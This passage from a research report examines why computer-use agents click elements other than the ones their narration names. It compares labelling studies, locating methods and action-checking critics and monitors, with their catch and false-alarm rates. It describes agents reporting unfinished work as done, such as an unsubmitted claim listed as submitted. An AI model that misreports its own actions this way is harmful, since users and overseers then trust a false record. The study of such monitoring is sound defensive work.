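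One suggested explanation is that the additional images fill the model's input with irrelevant detail and make it harder to place a click on the current screen. In one example, an agent has to open the transition settings in a slide program. Two versions of the agent write the same comment in their code, that they are clicking the Slide Transition icon on the right. The version with small cropped images as memory clicks at x = 1888 and succeeds. The version with full screenshots clicks at x = 1614, which is 274 pixels to the left and much too far off to be a slight error of aim.

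With cropped images and a more selective way of choosing them, grounding errors fell to 22.5% of tasks and success rose to 27.2%. Grounding errors fell partly because fewer tasks failed, and only failed tasks get labels. Among failed tasks, the share with a grounding error was about 33% without memory and 31% with the selective version. It was about 45% with full screenshots, so the increase with full screenshots is real if the labels are right.

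### How far to trust an AI judge's labels

Choi and colleagues report no comparison between their judge's labels and human ones, and other studies give reasons for caution about labels produced by AI models. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the causes that people and AI models identified for failed OSWorld tasks. The models chose the same broad category as the people in only 43% to 61% of cases. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently labelled 150 recorded failures and disagreed about the verdict or the category in 74 of them.

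Choosing a single cause is harder than deciding whether a task contains a particular error, so the judge used by Choi and colleagues may have done better than these figures suggest. But grounding errors are also hard to detect, because the agent's text is correct and only the screenshots and coordinates reveal the mistake. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on whether agents had completed their tasks. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, whereas changing which screenshots the judges saw changed 5% to 7%. A judge that relies so heavily on the text could overlook a click that contradicts it.

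The benchmark's verdicts are another source of error. Dong, Ma and colleagues concluded that 10.7% of their 150 recorded failures were successes that the scoring program had rejected, and that 4.7% came from tasks that could not be completed. On OSWorld alone, they put 10 of the 57 recorded failures in one of these two groups. In such runs, a judge will try to explain failures that did not happen or that the agent could not avoid. The problem is probably smaller for GPT-5.4-mini, which failed most of its tasks outright.

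### Grounding errors in three other failure counts

These three studies also sorted failures into categories, but their grounding categories differ in whether the agent must have named the right target.

In *CUADebug*, Zhang and colleagues assigned each of 204 failed OSWorld runs a single root cause, defined as the earliest step that introduced a new and decisive mistake. Two people labelled each run and discussed any disagreements. Before discussion, they chose the same broad category 94.6% of the time, but both could see an AI model's proposed answer, which may have increased their agreement.

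Grounding and interaction errors accounted for 25 of the 204 failures, or 12%. Four of these involved the wrong kind of click, drag or typing. The other 21 were errors in coordinates or element choice, which caused 8 of 144 failures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (6%), 6 of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (20%) and 7 of 30 for Qwen 3.5 (23%). With only 30 runs, the true share for Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%.

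A coordinate or element error is any case where the agent "targets the wrong coordinates, UI element, DOM node, or spatial region", whether or not it named the right target. Zhang and colleagues could also have counted some mismatches under reasoning, in a separate category for actions that do not match the agent's stated plan. An agent that writes "click Submit" and clicks Cancel fits both definitions. Adding the nine failures in that second category to the coordinate or element errors gives 30 of 204, or 15%, which is a generous estimate of how often a mismatch was the root cause.

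Sun and colleagues use a category closer to the definition in this report. They had people label 1,019 runs, 579 of which had failed, by agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. Their "action error" label applies when the plan and the target element were both correct but the agent did not turn them into a precise command. It also covers wrong keyboard shortcuts and invalid commands, so it is broader than missed clicks. The most common problem was an error of reasoning or planning, found in 86% of the failed runs. Because a run could carry several labels, that figure gives little indication of how many of the same runs also contained a missed click.

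Dong, Ma and colleagues define grounding errors by a weaker condition, requiring only a "plausible intent" followed by the wrong coordinates or control. They found 122 genuine failures in their sample and gave each a single diagnosis. Planning errors and errors in checking the result each outnumbered execution errors, which include grounding errors.

Their category definitions also exclude some missed clicks from the grounding count. If an agent has a workable plan but keeps repeating a click that changes nothing, they classify the failure as blindness to feedback, while Choi and colleagues' judge would classify it as a grounding error. Both classifications are defensible, because the agent missed the target and then failed to notice.

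| Study | Unit | Labels per unit | Condition on the agent's intention | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Zhou and colleagues | Step | One | Reasoning implies the reference action | AI model, with a sample checked by people |
| Choi and colleagues | Task | Several | Reasoning names the correct target | AI judge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed task | One | No correct target required | People |
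| Sun and colleagues | Failed task | Several | Plan and target both correct | People |
| Dong, Ma and colleagues | Failed task | One | Plausible intention | Two AI models, with people reviewing 104 of 150 |

### Why these figures do not give a single rate

Two of the studies used the OSWorld benchmark but labelled errors differently. In *CUADebug*, Zhang and colleagues found that coordinate or element errors were the root cause of failure in 8 of the 361 tasks Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempted, or about 2%. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.4-mini from Choi and colleagues is 27.5%, more than twelve times as high. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is the stronger agent, but the labelling rules must also account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues recorded an error only if it was the first decisive mistake, while Choi and colleagues recorded every grounding error that the judge found in a failed task.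 Separating these effects would require applying the same rules to both agents.

Rates per step and rates per task differ even more. If an agent misses with probability *p* at each step, and misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In tasks of 50 steps, the limit that Choi and colleagues set, a miss rate of 0.64% per step would produce at least one miss in 27.5% of tasks, and a rate of 10% per step would do so in more than 99%. An agent with an execution gap of 10% per step could therefore be far less reliable than one with a grounding error rate of 27.5% per task.

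The real relationship is more complicated, because agents tend to repeat a failed click, so misses cluster in a few tasks, and many tasks end well before 50 steps. Every task-level study also labels only failures, so none counts the misses that an agent noticed and corrected before succeeding, even though a person watching would have seen that the stated target and the click differed.

The share of failures caused by missed clicks can rise even as agents improve. Suppose an agent fails 80 of 100 tasks, 20 of them because of missed clicks. Its successor plans much better and fails only 20, 8 of them because of missed clicks. The share has risen from 25% to 40%, although the number of tasks lost to missed clicks has fallen by more than half. Developers need the share to decide what to fix next, but users who want to know how often an agent will press the wrong button need the rate per click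 or per task.

Neither SeeAct's results for GPT-4V nor the uncounted failure categories in *GUI-Perturbed* fill the gap.

The rates above also come from models weaker than the best available ones. The phone agents have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, GPT-5.4-mini is a small version of GPT-5.4, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet dates from 2025. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra probably misplace fewer clicks, given their high scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, but those scores can't be converted into a rate of misplaced clicks on targets the models name themselves.

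## Whether better locating methods remove the mismatch

If agents miss the targets they name because they locate them imprecisely, a model that locates targets better should also click what it names more often. Researchers have improved locating in several ways, and they usually report results for the same model with and without the change. Most of these results measure how often a model hits a target that someone else named, so evidence about a single model that writes its own narration has to come from whole tasks or from studies that compare its words with its actions.

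### Cropping in steps

Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Spotlight*, trained a model to narrow down the image before it answers. The model can request a quarter of the image, a rectangle defined by two corners, or the area that best matches a given colour. The software returns each crop as a new image and records where its top left corner lies on the original screenshot. When the model gives its final point, the software adds that corner's coordinates to locate the point on the original screenshot.

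Suppose the centre of the Submit button is at (940, 712) on a 3840 × 2160 screen. The model might first crop to a quarter of the screen with its top-left corner at (0, 540), then to a smaller rectangle with its top-left corner at (700, 640) on the full screen. In this second crop, the button is centred at (240, 72), and adding the crop's corner coordinates gives (940, 712). The second crop is small enough to reach the model without being shrunk, so the button's label stays legible.

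The model first imitated 2,561 recorded sessions in which a larger model used these tools, then trained with rewards on about 16,000 examples. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with small targets in professional software, this raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score from 38.7% to 52.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 26.8% to 38.7%. The tools alone were not enough, since UI-TARS-1.5 could barely use them in sequence before the training.

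Cropping should help most with near misses and with icons too small to make out, but it helps less with other difficulties. With cropping, UI-TARS-1.5 improved only from 61.9% to 62.7% on OSWorld-G, a set of ordinary desktop screens. Its score for fine manipulation rose by 2.7 points, but its score for recognising elements fell by 3.9, perhaps because a crop removes surroundings that help to identify a control. In the UI-Vision benchmark, accuracy on instructions that describe a target by its position rose only from 6.6% to 9.1%.

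The model can still invent a location with this method. If it first crops the wrong part of the screen, the target is no longer in view. The software keeps the earlier images, so the model can go back to them, but only if it notices that the target is missing.

### Choosing a region instead of writing digits

*GUI-Actor* removes the step in which a model writes coordinates as text. The model writes its click command as usual but puts a special marker where the numbers would go. An added component, the action head, then compares the model's internal representation of that marker with each patch of the screenshot. If *z* represents the marker and *zᵢ* represents patch *i*, both as lists of *d* numbers, the patch's score is

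αᵢ = (*z* · *zᵢ*) / √*d*.

The action head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the click goes to the region with the largest share. In training, every patch that overlaps the target's box counts as correct. Each patch is 28 pixels wide, so our 80 by 24 pixel Submit button covers about three of them. A model trained to write one exact point is penalised for any other point on the button, even though clicking there would work.

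The researchers also trained the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on the same data to write coordinates. That version scored 15.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 40.7% for the version that selects regions. The gap may overstate the benefit of selecting regions, because the coordinate-writing version got worse on this benchmark as training went on, and an earlier published model of the same design had scored 22.9%.

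A second experiment bears on why models miss. The researchers froze the base model and trained only the action head, which has about 103 million parameters. This version scored 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 1.6% for the untouched model and 15.6% for the fully trained version that writes coordinates. The frozen model's internal image features must therefore have contained much of the information needed to find the targets. This fits the idea that position information is lost when the model writes coordinates as digits, as seemed to happen with the coloured square on a grey background. It isn't proof, because the action head learned from about a million screenshots and could have learned some locating skill itself. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, the frozen version scored 74.9%, well below the 87.0% of the version that writes coordinates.

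Selecting a region avoids errors in converting a position into digits, but it does not guarantee that the region matches the narration. The marker's representation depends on the screenshot, the task and the preceding words, so the model can still write "click Submit" and select the patches of Cancel. Very small targets also remain difficult. The paper gives the example of icons under 10 by 10 pixels, since a single patch can contain such an icon and much else.

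### Rewarding any click inside the box

*GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps written coordinates but changes the training. Its grounding model receives a screenshot and a planner's sentence and proposes several points. A program gives each point a reward of 1 if it falls inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. Training then makes points that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

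Suppose the model proposes eight points for the Submit button and two of them hit. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each hit gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each miss gets about −0.6. If all eight points miss, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that example. The method is therefore better suited to a button that the model sometimes hits than to an icon that it never recognises.

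Simple rewards worked best on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 7B model scored 50.1% when only the click counted, 46.9% when it also had to write out its reasoning, and 42.2% when it was also rewarded for predicting the target's box. The 32B model scored 63.6%, up from 55.3% for OpenCUA-32B, the model it started from. On OSWorld-G, the gain was 5.6 points with the original instructions but only 2.0 with refined ones, so some of the improvement may come from better handling of loosely worded requests, which planners also produce.

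In a two-model agent, this reward comes close to rewarding agreement between the stated target and the click, because the planner's sentence states the target and the box encloses the element it describes. A single model that writes its own narration doesn't get this benefit, because the reward doesn't depend on what it wrote. The reward also doesn't encourage the model to decline requests. Before the training, OpenCUA-32B correctly refused 7.4% of requests for elements that were not on the screen, and afterward it refused none.

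### Showing the model where it missed

*See, Point, Refine* (Mittal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on placing a text cursor in the code editor VS Code. The 257 targets are mostly gaps between two characters. If the model's first point misses, the harness marks that point with a red cross on a clean copy of the screenshot and prompts the model again, with a message that the answer was wrong.

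With the best-performing prompt, GPT-5.4 hit 98 targets (38.1%), up from 53 (20.6%). Claude Opus 4.6 gained only two targets, rising from 4.3% to 5.1%. Claude usually missed by a small distance. Its points averaged about 32 pixels from the target, compared with 80 for GPT-5.4. The cross reduced Claude's average distance by just one pixel.

The experiment gives the model help that it would not have in real use. The harness checks each click against the correct answer and allows a second attempt only after a miss, so the score can never go down. GPT-5.4 hit 45 of the 204 targets it had first missed, but some of those hits may have come from having another try, since the experiment did not test a second attempt without the cross.

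In a more realistic version, the model checks its own point. *LookAgain* (2026) describes a model that marks its point, inspects an enlarged crop around the mark, and then either confirms the point or proposes another. In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025), the model moves a virtual cursor and determines when it has reached the target. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 26.8% to 56.5%, more than step-by-step cropping achieved from the same starting point. The trained model needed at most two steps in 95% of cases.

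Looking again at the screen with the proposed click marked can correct a near miss. It can also correct an invented location if the model compares the mark with the element it described. It is less likely to help if the model has mistaken one icon for another, because the mark will then appear to be in the right place.

### Large gains on hard screenshots, small gains on whole tasks

The gains are much smaller on more ordinary screens than on ScreenSpot-Pro.

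| Source | Change | Same base model | ScreenSpot-Pro | More ordinary screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Cropping in steps | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.7% → 52.8% | 61.9% → 62.7% (OSWorld-G) |
| *GUI-Actor* | Region instead of digits | Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.6% → 40.7% | 87.0% → 89.5% (ScreenSpot-v2) |
| *GTA1* | Reward for hits | OpenCUA-32B | 55.3% → 63.6% | 93.4% → 95.2% (ScreenSpot-v2) |

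This is partly because scores near 90% leave little room to improve. But an agent doing everyday work mostly uses screens like these, so its success may rise far less than a ScreenSpot-Pro score suggests.

*GTA1* provides the best evidence on this point because it tests complete agents with the same planner and two different grounding models. The larger grounding model scores 13.5 points higher than the smaller one on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of the OSWorld desktop tasks.

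| Planner | 7B grounding model | 32B grounding model |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 61.0% | 63.4% |

The better grounding model added a little over 2 points with either planner. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 as the planner added about 8 points, but the planner model also chose among several proposed actions at each step, so this change affected more than planning. But on a set of Windows tasks, better grounding added 3.3 points with o3 and 1.4 with GPT-5, and changing the planner made almost no difference.

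The paper's comparison with an older grounding model, Jedi-7B, is less useful because the agent using GTA1-7B also sampled several plans at each step. With o3 as the planner, that agent completed 53.1% of tasks and the one using Jedi-7B completed 51.0%. On the original OSWorld, sampling alone raised success from 43.4% to 45.2%, a gain nearly as large as the difference between the two agents.

*GUI-Actor* also held the planner fixed, using GPT-4o on 49 Windows tasks. The agent completed two tasks with a grounding model that writes coordinates and six with one that selects regions. The result is encouraging, but a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

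Better locating therefore seems to help modestly with whole tasks. The small gain doesn't mean missed clicks are rare. The 7B model was already fairly accurate, agents can sometimes recover from a miss, and a task may still fail because of a bad plan even when the click is right. None of these experiments measured how often clicks missed the stated target.

### Training the words and the action to agree

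*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did measure agreement, along with locating and task success. It starts with a problem in ordinary reward-based training, where the model writes eight responses for each step and each response gets a score relative to the group's average. Training then applies that score to every token of the response. Suppose the reasoning ends with "click Submit at (940, 712)" but the action clicks (884, 712), and the response scores −0.8. Training then makes both the wrong click and the correct sentence less likely.

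PACT changes the correct sentence's score to 0 and keeps the action's score at −0.8. It also copies the response, replaces the wrong action with the recorded one, and trains the model to prefer the recorded action to the wrong one after the same reasoning. The researchers compared four versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained on 10,000 steps from phone tasks. They trained separate versions for the OSWorld desktop tasks.

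| Training | Locating (ScreenSpot-v2, phone screens) | Plan and action agree (AndroidControl) | AndroidWorld tasks | OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 91.8% | 83.7% | 60.3% | 40.9% |
| Plus correction of any wrong action | 96.0% | 80.0% | 61.2% | 41.2% |
| Correction only where the plan was right | 95.4% | 86.4% | 62.9% | 42.6% |
| Full PACT, which also protects the right plan | 96.0% | 89.7% | 69.0% | 44.2% |

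Better locating does not necessarily make an agent's actions match its words. Correcting every wrong action improved locating by 4.2 points but lowered agreement between words and actions by 3.7 points. In AndroidControl's other setting, where each step comes with its own instruction, agreement fell by 7.9 points.

Agreement could have fallen without mismatches becoming more common, though. This version learned the recorded action even after reasoning that pointed elsewhere, so it may have produced more correct actions after wrong reasoning, which also lowers agreement.

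The comparison between this version and full PACT is more informative. Both locate targets equally well, at 96.0%, but full PACT's agreement is 9.7 points higher, and it completed 80 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 71 for this version. Imprecise locating cannot easily explain these differences. This is the best support so far for treating the link between words and action as a separate problem, although nine tasks is a small margin.

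It is uncertain how far the result applies to clicks, because the agreement score also covers the type of action and the direction of a swipe. In one of the paper's examples, the model's reasoning describes tapping a "+" button, but its action launches an app. In another, the reasoning describes a swipe down, but the action is a swipe up. For a click, the program that selects responses for correction also requires the reasoning to contain an explicit coordinate. It cannot check a response that contains only "click Submit", so the most typical mismatch receives no direct correction.

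Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, directly reward agreement between an agent's reasoning and its action. Their reward is a weighted sum of two scores, one for matching the recorded action and one for matching the model's own reasoning. Rules compute the second score and give vague reasoning a neutral mark. The main reported gain, from 13.9% to 80.2%, comes from tests in which the agent should handle missing or conflicting information safely, for example by going back or stopping, so it is weak evidence on whether the method reduces missed clicks.

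Cai and colleagues object that a reward for consistency does not determine whether the model changes its words or its click. A model that writes "click Submit" and clicks Cancel could become consistent by writing "click Cancel". Hu and colleagues limit this risk by separately rewarding the model for matching the recorded action, so a consistent pair of errors still loses that part of the reward.

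Some disagreements start in the training data. In the GUI-Libra pipeline that Yang and colleagues built, the model that writes the reasoning may depart from the recorded action with good reason, but the coordinates stay as recorded. Their filtering therefore has to remove some disagreements that the pipeline introduced.

### Choosing elements from the page's code

An agent that chooses elements from the page's code or accessibility data never has to give a coordinate. On a well-built web form, this removes near misses, rounding errors and scaling faults, which none of the training methods described here is guaranteed to do. One could therefore argue that training agents to predict coordinates better is unnecessary.

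But the agent still has to choose the right entry. In the SeeAct experiment, GPT-4V often failed to do this even when given text choices taken from the page's code, partly because several buttons can have identical code. Newer models probably choose better, but pages can still contain these duplicates.

A wrong label can also do more harm than a slightly wrong coordinate, which sometimes lands on empty background and does nothing. A valid but wrong label always selects another element. If Submit is e12 and Cancel is e13, an agent that means to click Submit but sends "e13" will click Cancel.

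Sometimes the right entry is missing or inaccurate. *GUI-Actor* describes page data as often noisy, inconsistent or unavailable, depending on the platform. *GTA1* reports that boxes taken from accessibility tools and page code did not always match the visible screen, because of animations and delays in drawing the page. It cleaned its training data by running a program that detects elements in the image and discarding any example whose box did not overlap a detected element enough. The threshold was 0.3 for the shared area divided by the combined area. The same fault can affect a working agent, because a harness that clicks the centre of an outdated box can miss even when the model chose the right label.

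A label also identifies a whole element, not a point inside it. An agent that has to put the cursor between two characters in VS Code could select the editor by its label, but it would still need coordinates or keyboard commands to place the cursor there.

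## Whether automatic checks can catch the mismatch

A program can look for a mismatch before the click, when it can still prevent the harm, or after it. Checking afterward may be too late, but the program can then examine what the click did.

### Marking the click before it happens

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes HiViG, a system in which a second model, the critic, reviews each action before the harness carries it out. Earlier critics tended to rely on the agent's description of its action. In one example, an agent wrote "Click on the Sales menu" but gave coordinates on the neighbouring Catalog icon. An older critic, GUI-Critic-R1, approved the click because the description suited the task.

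HiViG draws a red X on the screenshot at the proposed coordinates. The critic's prompt then sets out a fixed sequence:

1. Read the text or icon directly under the centre of the X.
2. Look at the neighbouring elements and decide which one the click would hit.
3. Compare that element with what the agent says it is doing.
4. Predict how the screen will change.
5. Rate the action "Good" or "Bad" according to whether that change serves the task.

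In the Submit example, the X would appear at (884, 712), on the word "Cancel", which doesn't match the agent's sentence. After a "Bad" rating, the agent receives an explanation and proposes another action. The system allows only one review per step, so the revised click apparently goes ahead unchecked.

Lee and colleagues trained the critic on 32,000 examples of this task. Half contained actions from successful recordings, and half contained actions that an AI model had altered to introduce one of 12 kinds of error. Two of these resemble mismatches. In a "grounding error", the click lands in empty space near the right target. In an "action-operation misalignment", the agent's words don't match its command, as when it says it will open the Tasks app but taps the camera. The researchers hid the agent's words in 30% of examples so that the critic had to rely on the image. They also trained the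 same model on another 20,000 examples to keep a running summary of the agent's progress.

The altered examples were imperfect. Three of the researchers tried to pick the correct action in a sample of 50 without seeing the labels, and their majority choice matched the original label only 72.3% of the time.

HiViG raised the average success rate across web, phone and Windows tasks from 31.0% to 38.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 41.4% to 50.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. The researchers also tested its two parts separately on 154 web tasks.

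| Help given to the agent | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 30.5% |
| Review of each action | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary of progress | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

Reviewing actions helped, but the summary helped more. When agents already had the summary, adding the review led to only three more completed tasks for Qwen and four for Gemini. The review also checks for other errors, such as finishing too early, so those extra tasks may not have involved misplaced clicks.

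### How many wrong actions the critic stops

Lee and colleagues tested the critic on OS-Critic-Bench, a set of proposed actions that people had labelled as valid or invalid. The critic's overall accuracy was 59.3%. It rejected only 1.9% of valid actions, and 89.7% of its rejections were justified. Lee and colleagues did not report a separate detection rate for grounding errors.

These figures imply that the critic caught roughly 18% of invalid actions. For every 1,000 valid actions, it wrongly rejected 19. If those 19 were 10.3% of its rejections, it also rejected about 165 invalid actions. For its accuracy to be 59.3%, there must have been about 930 invalid actions per 1,000 valid ones.

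The rate for mismatches could be higher, because a marked click on the wrong button should be easier to spot than a poor plan. The benchmark also differs from the critic's training data. Still, Lee and colleagues found that the critic could miss small visual differences. It approved a click on "dark red" in Windows Paint when the task called for "red". Similar toolbar icons could cause the same error.

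The method can also miss software faults. It marks the model's point on the screenshot that the model received, much like the replay test described earlier. If the harness fails to multiply the coordinates by three, the X still appears on Submit and the critic approves, but the click lands elsewhere. A critic could catch this fault if the harness drew the X at the final click coordinates on a new full-size screenshot.

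### Agreement among repeated predictions

A model that is unsure where a button is should give scattered answers if it has to locate the button many times. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, use this idea to improve accuracy. They sample 64 predictions for the same instruction, with some randomness. Each prediction covers a region *Rₖ*, which is either the box that the model returned or a 50-pixel square around its point. The number of votes for a pixel is

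*v*(*x*, *y*) = the number of regions *Rₖ* that contain (*x*, *y*).

The largest connected area with the highest count becomes the consensus region, and its centre becomes the click.

Suppose 40 of the 64 points fall at (940, 712), in the middle of Submit, and 24 at (884, 712), on Cancel. The squares around the two points do not overlap, so the highest count is 40, or 62.5% of the votes. A harness could treat such a low share as a warning and pause. Du and colleagues measured only whether the consensus click was more accurate than a single prediction, and did not test such a warning.

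Accuracy usually improved, but the gains varied. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 19.8% to 24.0%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose only from 40.9% to 41.2%, a net gain of about four targets out of 1,581. Models that return points gained less than models that return boxes, perhaps because a fixed square is a poor estimate of the target's size.

The squares can also overlap when the points are on different elements. Suppose one point falls at x = 884, on Cancel, and another at x = 905, on Submit. Their squares overlap between 880 and 909, so the method counts the points as agreeing, and the centre of the overlap is in the gap between the buttons. If the harness has a list of elements, counting the points that land on each one would measure agreement better.

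No check of this kind can catch a consistent error. If all 64 points land on Cancel, agreement is perfect and the click is still wrong. A model with a consistent bias, like the downward clicks of UI-TARS 1.5 on plain grey images, would probably repeat it in most samples. Du and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that voting can correct imprecise predictions but not a model that fails to recognise the target at all.

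Training models by rewarding predictions that agreed with the consensus raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 from 80.1% to 85.1%. It also made the predictions more alike, so the researchers had to increase the randomness before voting helped again. A model trained this way may be more accurate, but its errors may be harder to detect because its predictions disagree less when it is wrong.

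### Reading the name of the element under the point

The harness can check a click more directly than by testing whether coordinates agree with one another. It looks up the element at the final screen position and compares its name with the agent's stated target. If the agent writes "click Submit" and the lookup returns "Cancel", the harness stops. Web browsers have a built-in function that returns the topmost element at a point, and desktop accessibility software offers similar lookups.

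This check needs no image model and can run just before the click, after the harness has converted the coordinates. It could therefore catch a missing scale factor or a button that has moved, which a mark on the original screenshot would not reveal. It would also work for agents that use element labels. With Microsoft's Playwright tool, for example, a harness could look up the element's reference and compare its name with the agent's description.

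The closest tested equivalent to a plain lookup is the first step of HiViG's prompt, where the critic reads the text under the X from the image. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a related comparison to prepare training data for its open-source agents. A model checked whether each short action description matched the screenshot and the recorded command, and the researchers excluded the steps it judged wrong from training. Neither result shows how many mismatches such a lookup would catch.

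Its success would depend heavily on the names:

- Missing names: a button that shows only an icon may have no text for the harness to read, and drawings and remote desktops pose the same problem here as they do for element labels.
- Duplicate names: on a page with five Schedule buttons, the lookup returns "Schedule" whichever one the agent is about to click.
- Different wording: an agent may write "click the Send button" when the button's name is Submit, so a strict comparison raises a false alarm. A language model could accept synonyms, but it would also make mistakes.
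- Nested elements: the point may fall on a small image inside the button, so the harness also has to check the elements that enclose it.

A lookup inside the browser cannot detect another program's window on top of the page, like the transparent status window that blocked a WhatsApp message. It also cannot detect when a page has given a control a false name.

### Comparing the screen before and after

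Many agents check a click by comparing the screenshots taken before and after it. Ma and colleagues found that the usual method, in which a model looks at both images and gives a verdict in one step, often fails on large desktop screens. They attributed 61 of 223 failed tasks to wrong verdicts in tests of GUI-Owl-32B on OSWorld-Verified. In most of those cases, the model had misread what changed.

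Their alternative separates the description of the changes from the verdict. A program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel, draws numbered boxes around the areas that differ, and circles the position of the click. A model then describes each change and discards irrelevant ones, such as a clock advancing by a minute. It receives only the type and coordinates of the action, to keep the action's purpose from biasing the description. In the last step, the model receives the purpose and decides whether the action succeeded.

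Step-by-step human checks showed that this raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 80.4% to 87.5%. Wrong verdicts then accounted for 27 of 199 failed tasks. Across four models, average task success rose by 5.9 points on OSWorld-Verified and 5.0 points on a set of Windows tasks. Both parts of the method mattered. With GUI-Owl-32B, drawing the boxes without separating the two stages raised success by only 0.3 points, while the full method raised it by 7 points.

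About one verdict in eight was still wrong, and Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were misplaced clicks that the model accepted. Their examples show errors in both directions. In one, an agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked in the right place, but the only sign of success was a thin text cursor. The older method missed the cursor and marked the click as failed four times in a row. In another, an agent tried to drag a table down a slide. The older method accepted the drag because something moved, although the agent had probably moved the wrong object.

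A visible change is weak evidence that the agent pressed the intended element, because neighbouring controls often have similar effects. Submit and Cancel may both close the form and return to the same list of claims, and Sales and Catalog both open a menu. In Ma and colleagues' method, the circle shows where the click went, but the prompt for that stage covers only what changed, not which element was under the circle. Adding a question about the element would bring the method closer to the critic's check.

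An unchanged screen is also ambiguous. The prompt for the final verdict allows the model to assume that a click succeeded even if nothing visibly changed, because some correct clicks, such as choosing a colour before drawing, have no visible effect. A click that misses the colour and lands on empty background may also leave the screen unchanged.

Even when a check correctly detects a mistake, the agent may not fix it. In a second attempt at the slide task, the newer method detected that the text had moved instead of the table, but the agent continued without undoing the change and saved the file. Lee and colleagues cite sending an email and deleting a file as actions that cannot be undone, and a cancelled form may be just as hard to recover. A check that depends on the next screenshot comes too late to prevent these actions.

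### How "clicked Submit" spreads

If no check catches the mismatch, the agent's own words can become its record of what happened. Screenshots take up a lot of a model's input, so agents usually keep only the latest few. Wang and colleagues' agents keep three by default, along with a short description of every earlier action. Lee and colleagues kept the full list of past actions, with four screenshots for Qwen3-VL-32B and two for Gemini-3-Flash.

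Suppose an agent that keeps only its three most recent screenshots writes "click Submit" at step 12 but hits Cancel. The screenshot at step 13 shows the list of claims without the one it was filing, which a careful agent might notice. If it doesn't, it moves on to the next claim, and by step 16 its history still includes the words "click Submit" but not the screenshot with the two buttons. Even if the history also includes the coordinate (884, 712), the agent no longer has the image showing what was there. It may then assume at every later step that the first claim went through, and may list it as submitted in its final report to the user.

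A summary can reinforce the false record. In one of Lee and colleagues' phone tasks, the agent tried to delete an alarm but only hid its detailed settings. The alarm was still on the screen, yet the critic's running summary recorded a successful deletion, and the agent would plan its next step from that summary. Errors can spread in a similar way in Ma and colleagues' system, which sends the verdict on each action to the planner. The planner therefore receives a false verdict of success as if it were independent confirmation.

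Wang and colleagues observed that current agents are poor at recognising their own mistakes and deciding when to stop, which they cite as one reason extra steps help so little. Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps raised the success rate of their 32-billion-parameter agent only from 34.1% to 34.8%, although many tasks did not need the extra steps. In their tests, one stray click or a forgotten "Save" could turn a correct solution into a failure. An agent that treats the file as saved has nothing to prompt it to check, even if it has steps left.

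### False alarms and delay

A check that flags more actions can catch more errors, but it also stops more correct clicks. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for DeAction, a check that reviews proposed actions before they happen. They tested it on 2,264 steps, 1,000 of which people had labelled as departures from the user's task. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the reviewer, DeAction caught 76.8% of the departures, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Task Shield, an earlier method, caught more departures with GPT-5.1 Instant, but only about half of its alarms were correct.

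Nearly half of the steps in that test were wrong, but in ordinary use most actions are right, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical run of 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong.

| Check | Wrong actions stopped, of 50 | Right actions stopped, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| HiViG critic | 9 | 18 |
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 38 | 65 |
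| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Instant | 43 | 235 |
| Task Shield, GPT-5.1 Instant | 44 | 631 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. HiViG's rates come from a different benchmark, DeAction compares actions with the user's task instead of the agent's words, and Ning and colleagues excluded clicks on empty regions from their test. The figures therefore illustrate the trade-off but do not measure how well any of these checks finds mismatches. In every row, however, false alarms outnumber the errors caught.

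A false alarm requires at least one more call to the model and can lead the agent to abandon a correct click. Gemini-3-Flash completed 22.1% of web tasks when GUI-Critic-R1 reviewed its actions, down from 30.5% with no critic.

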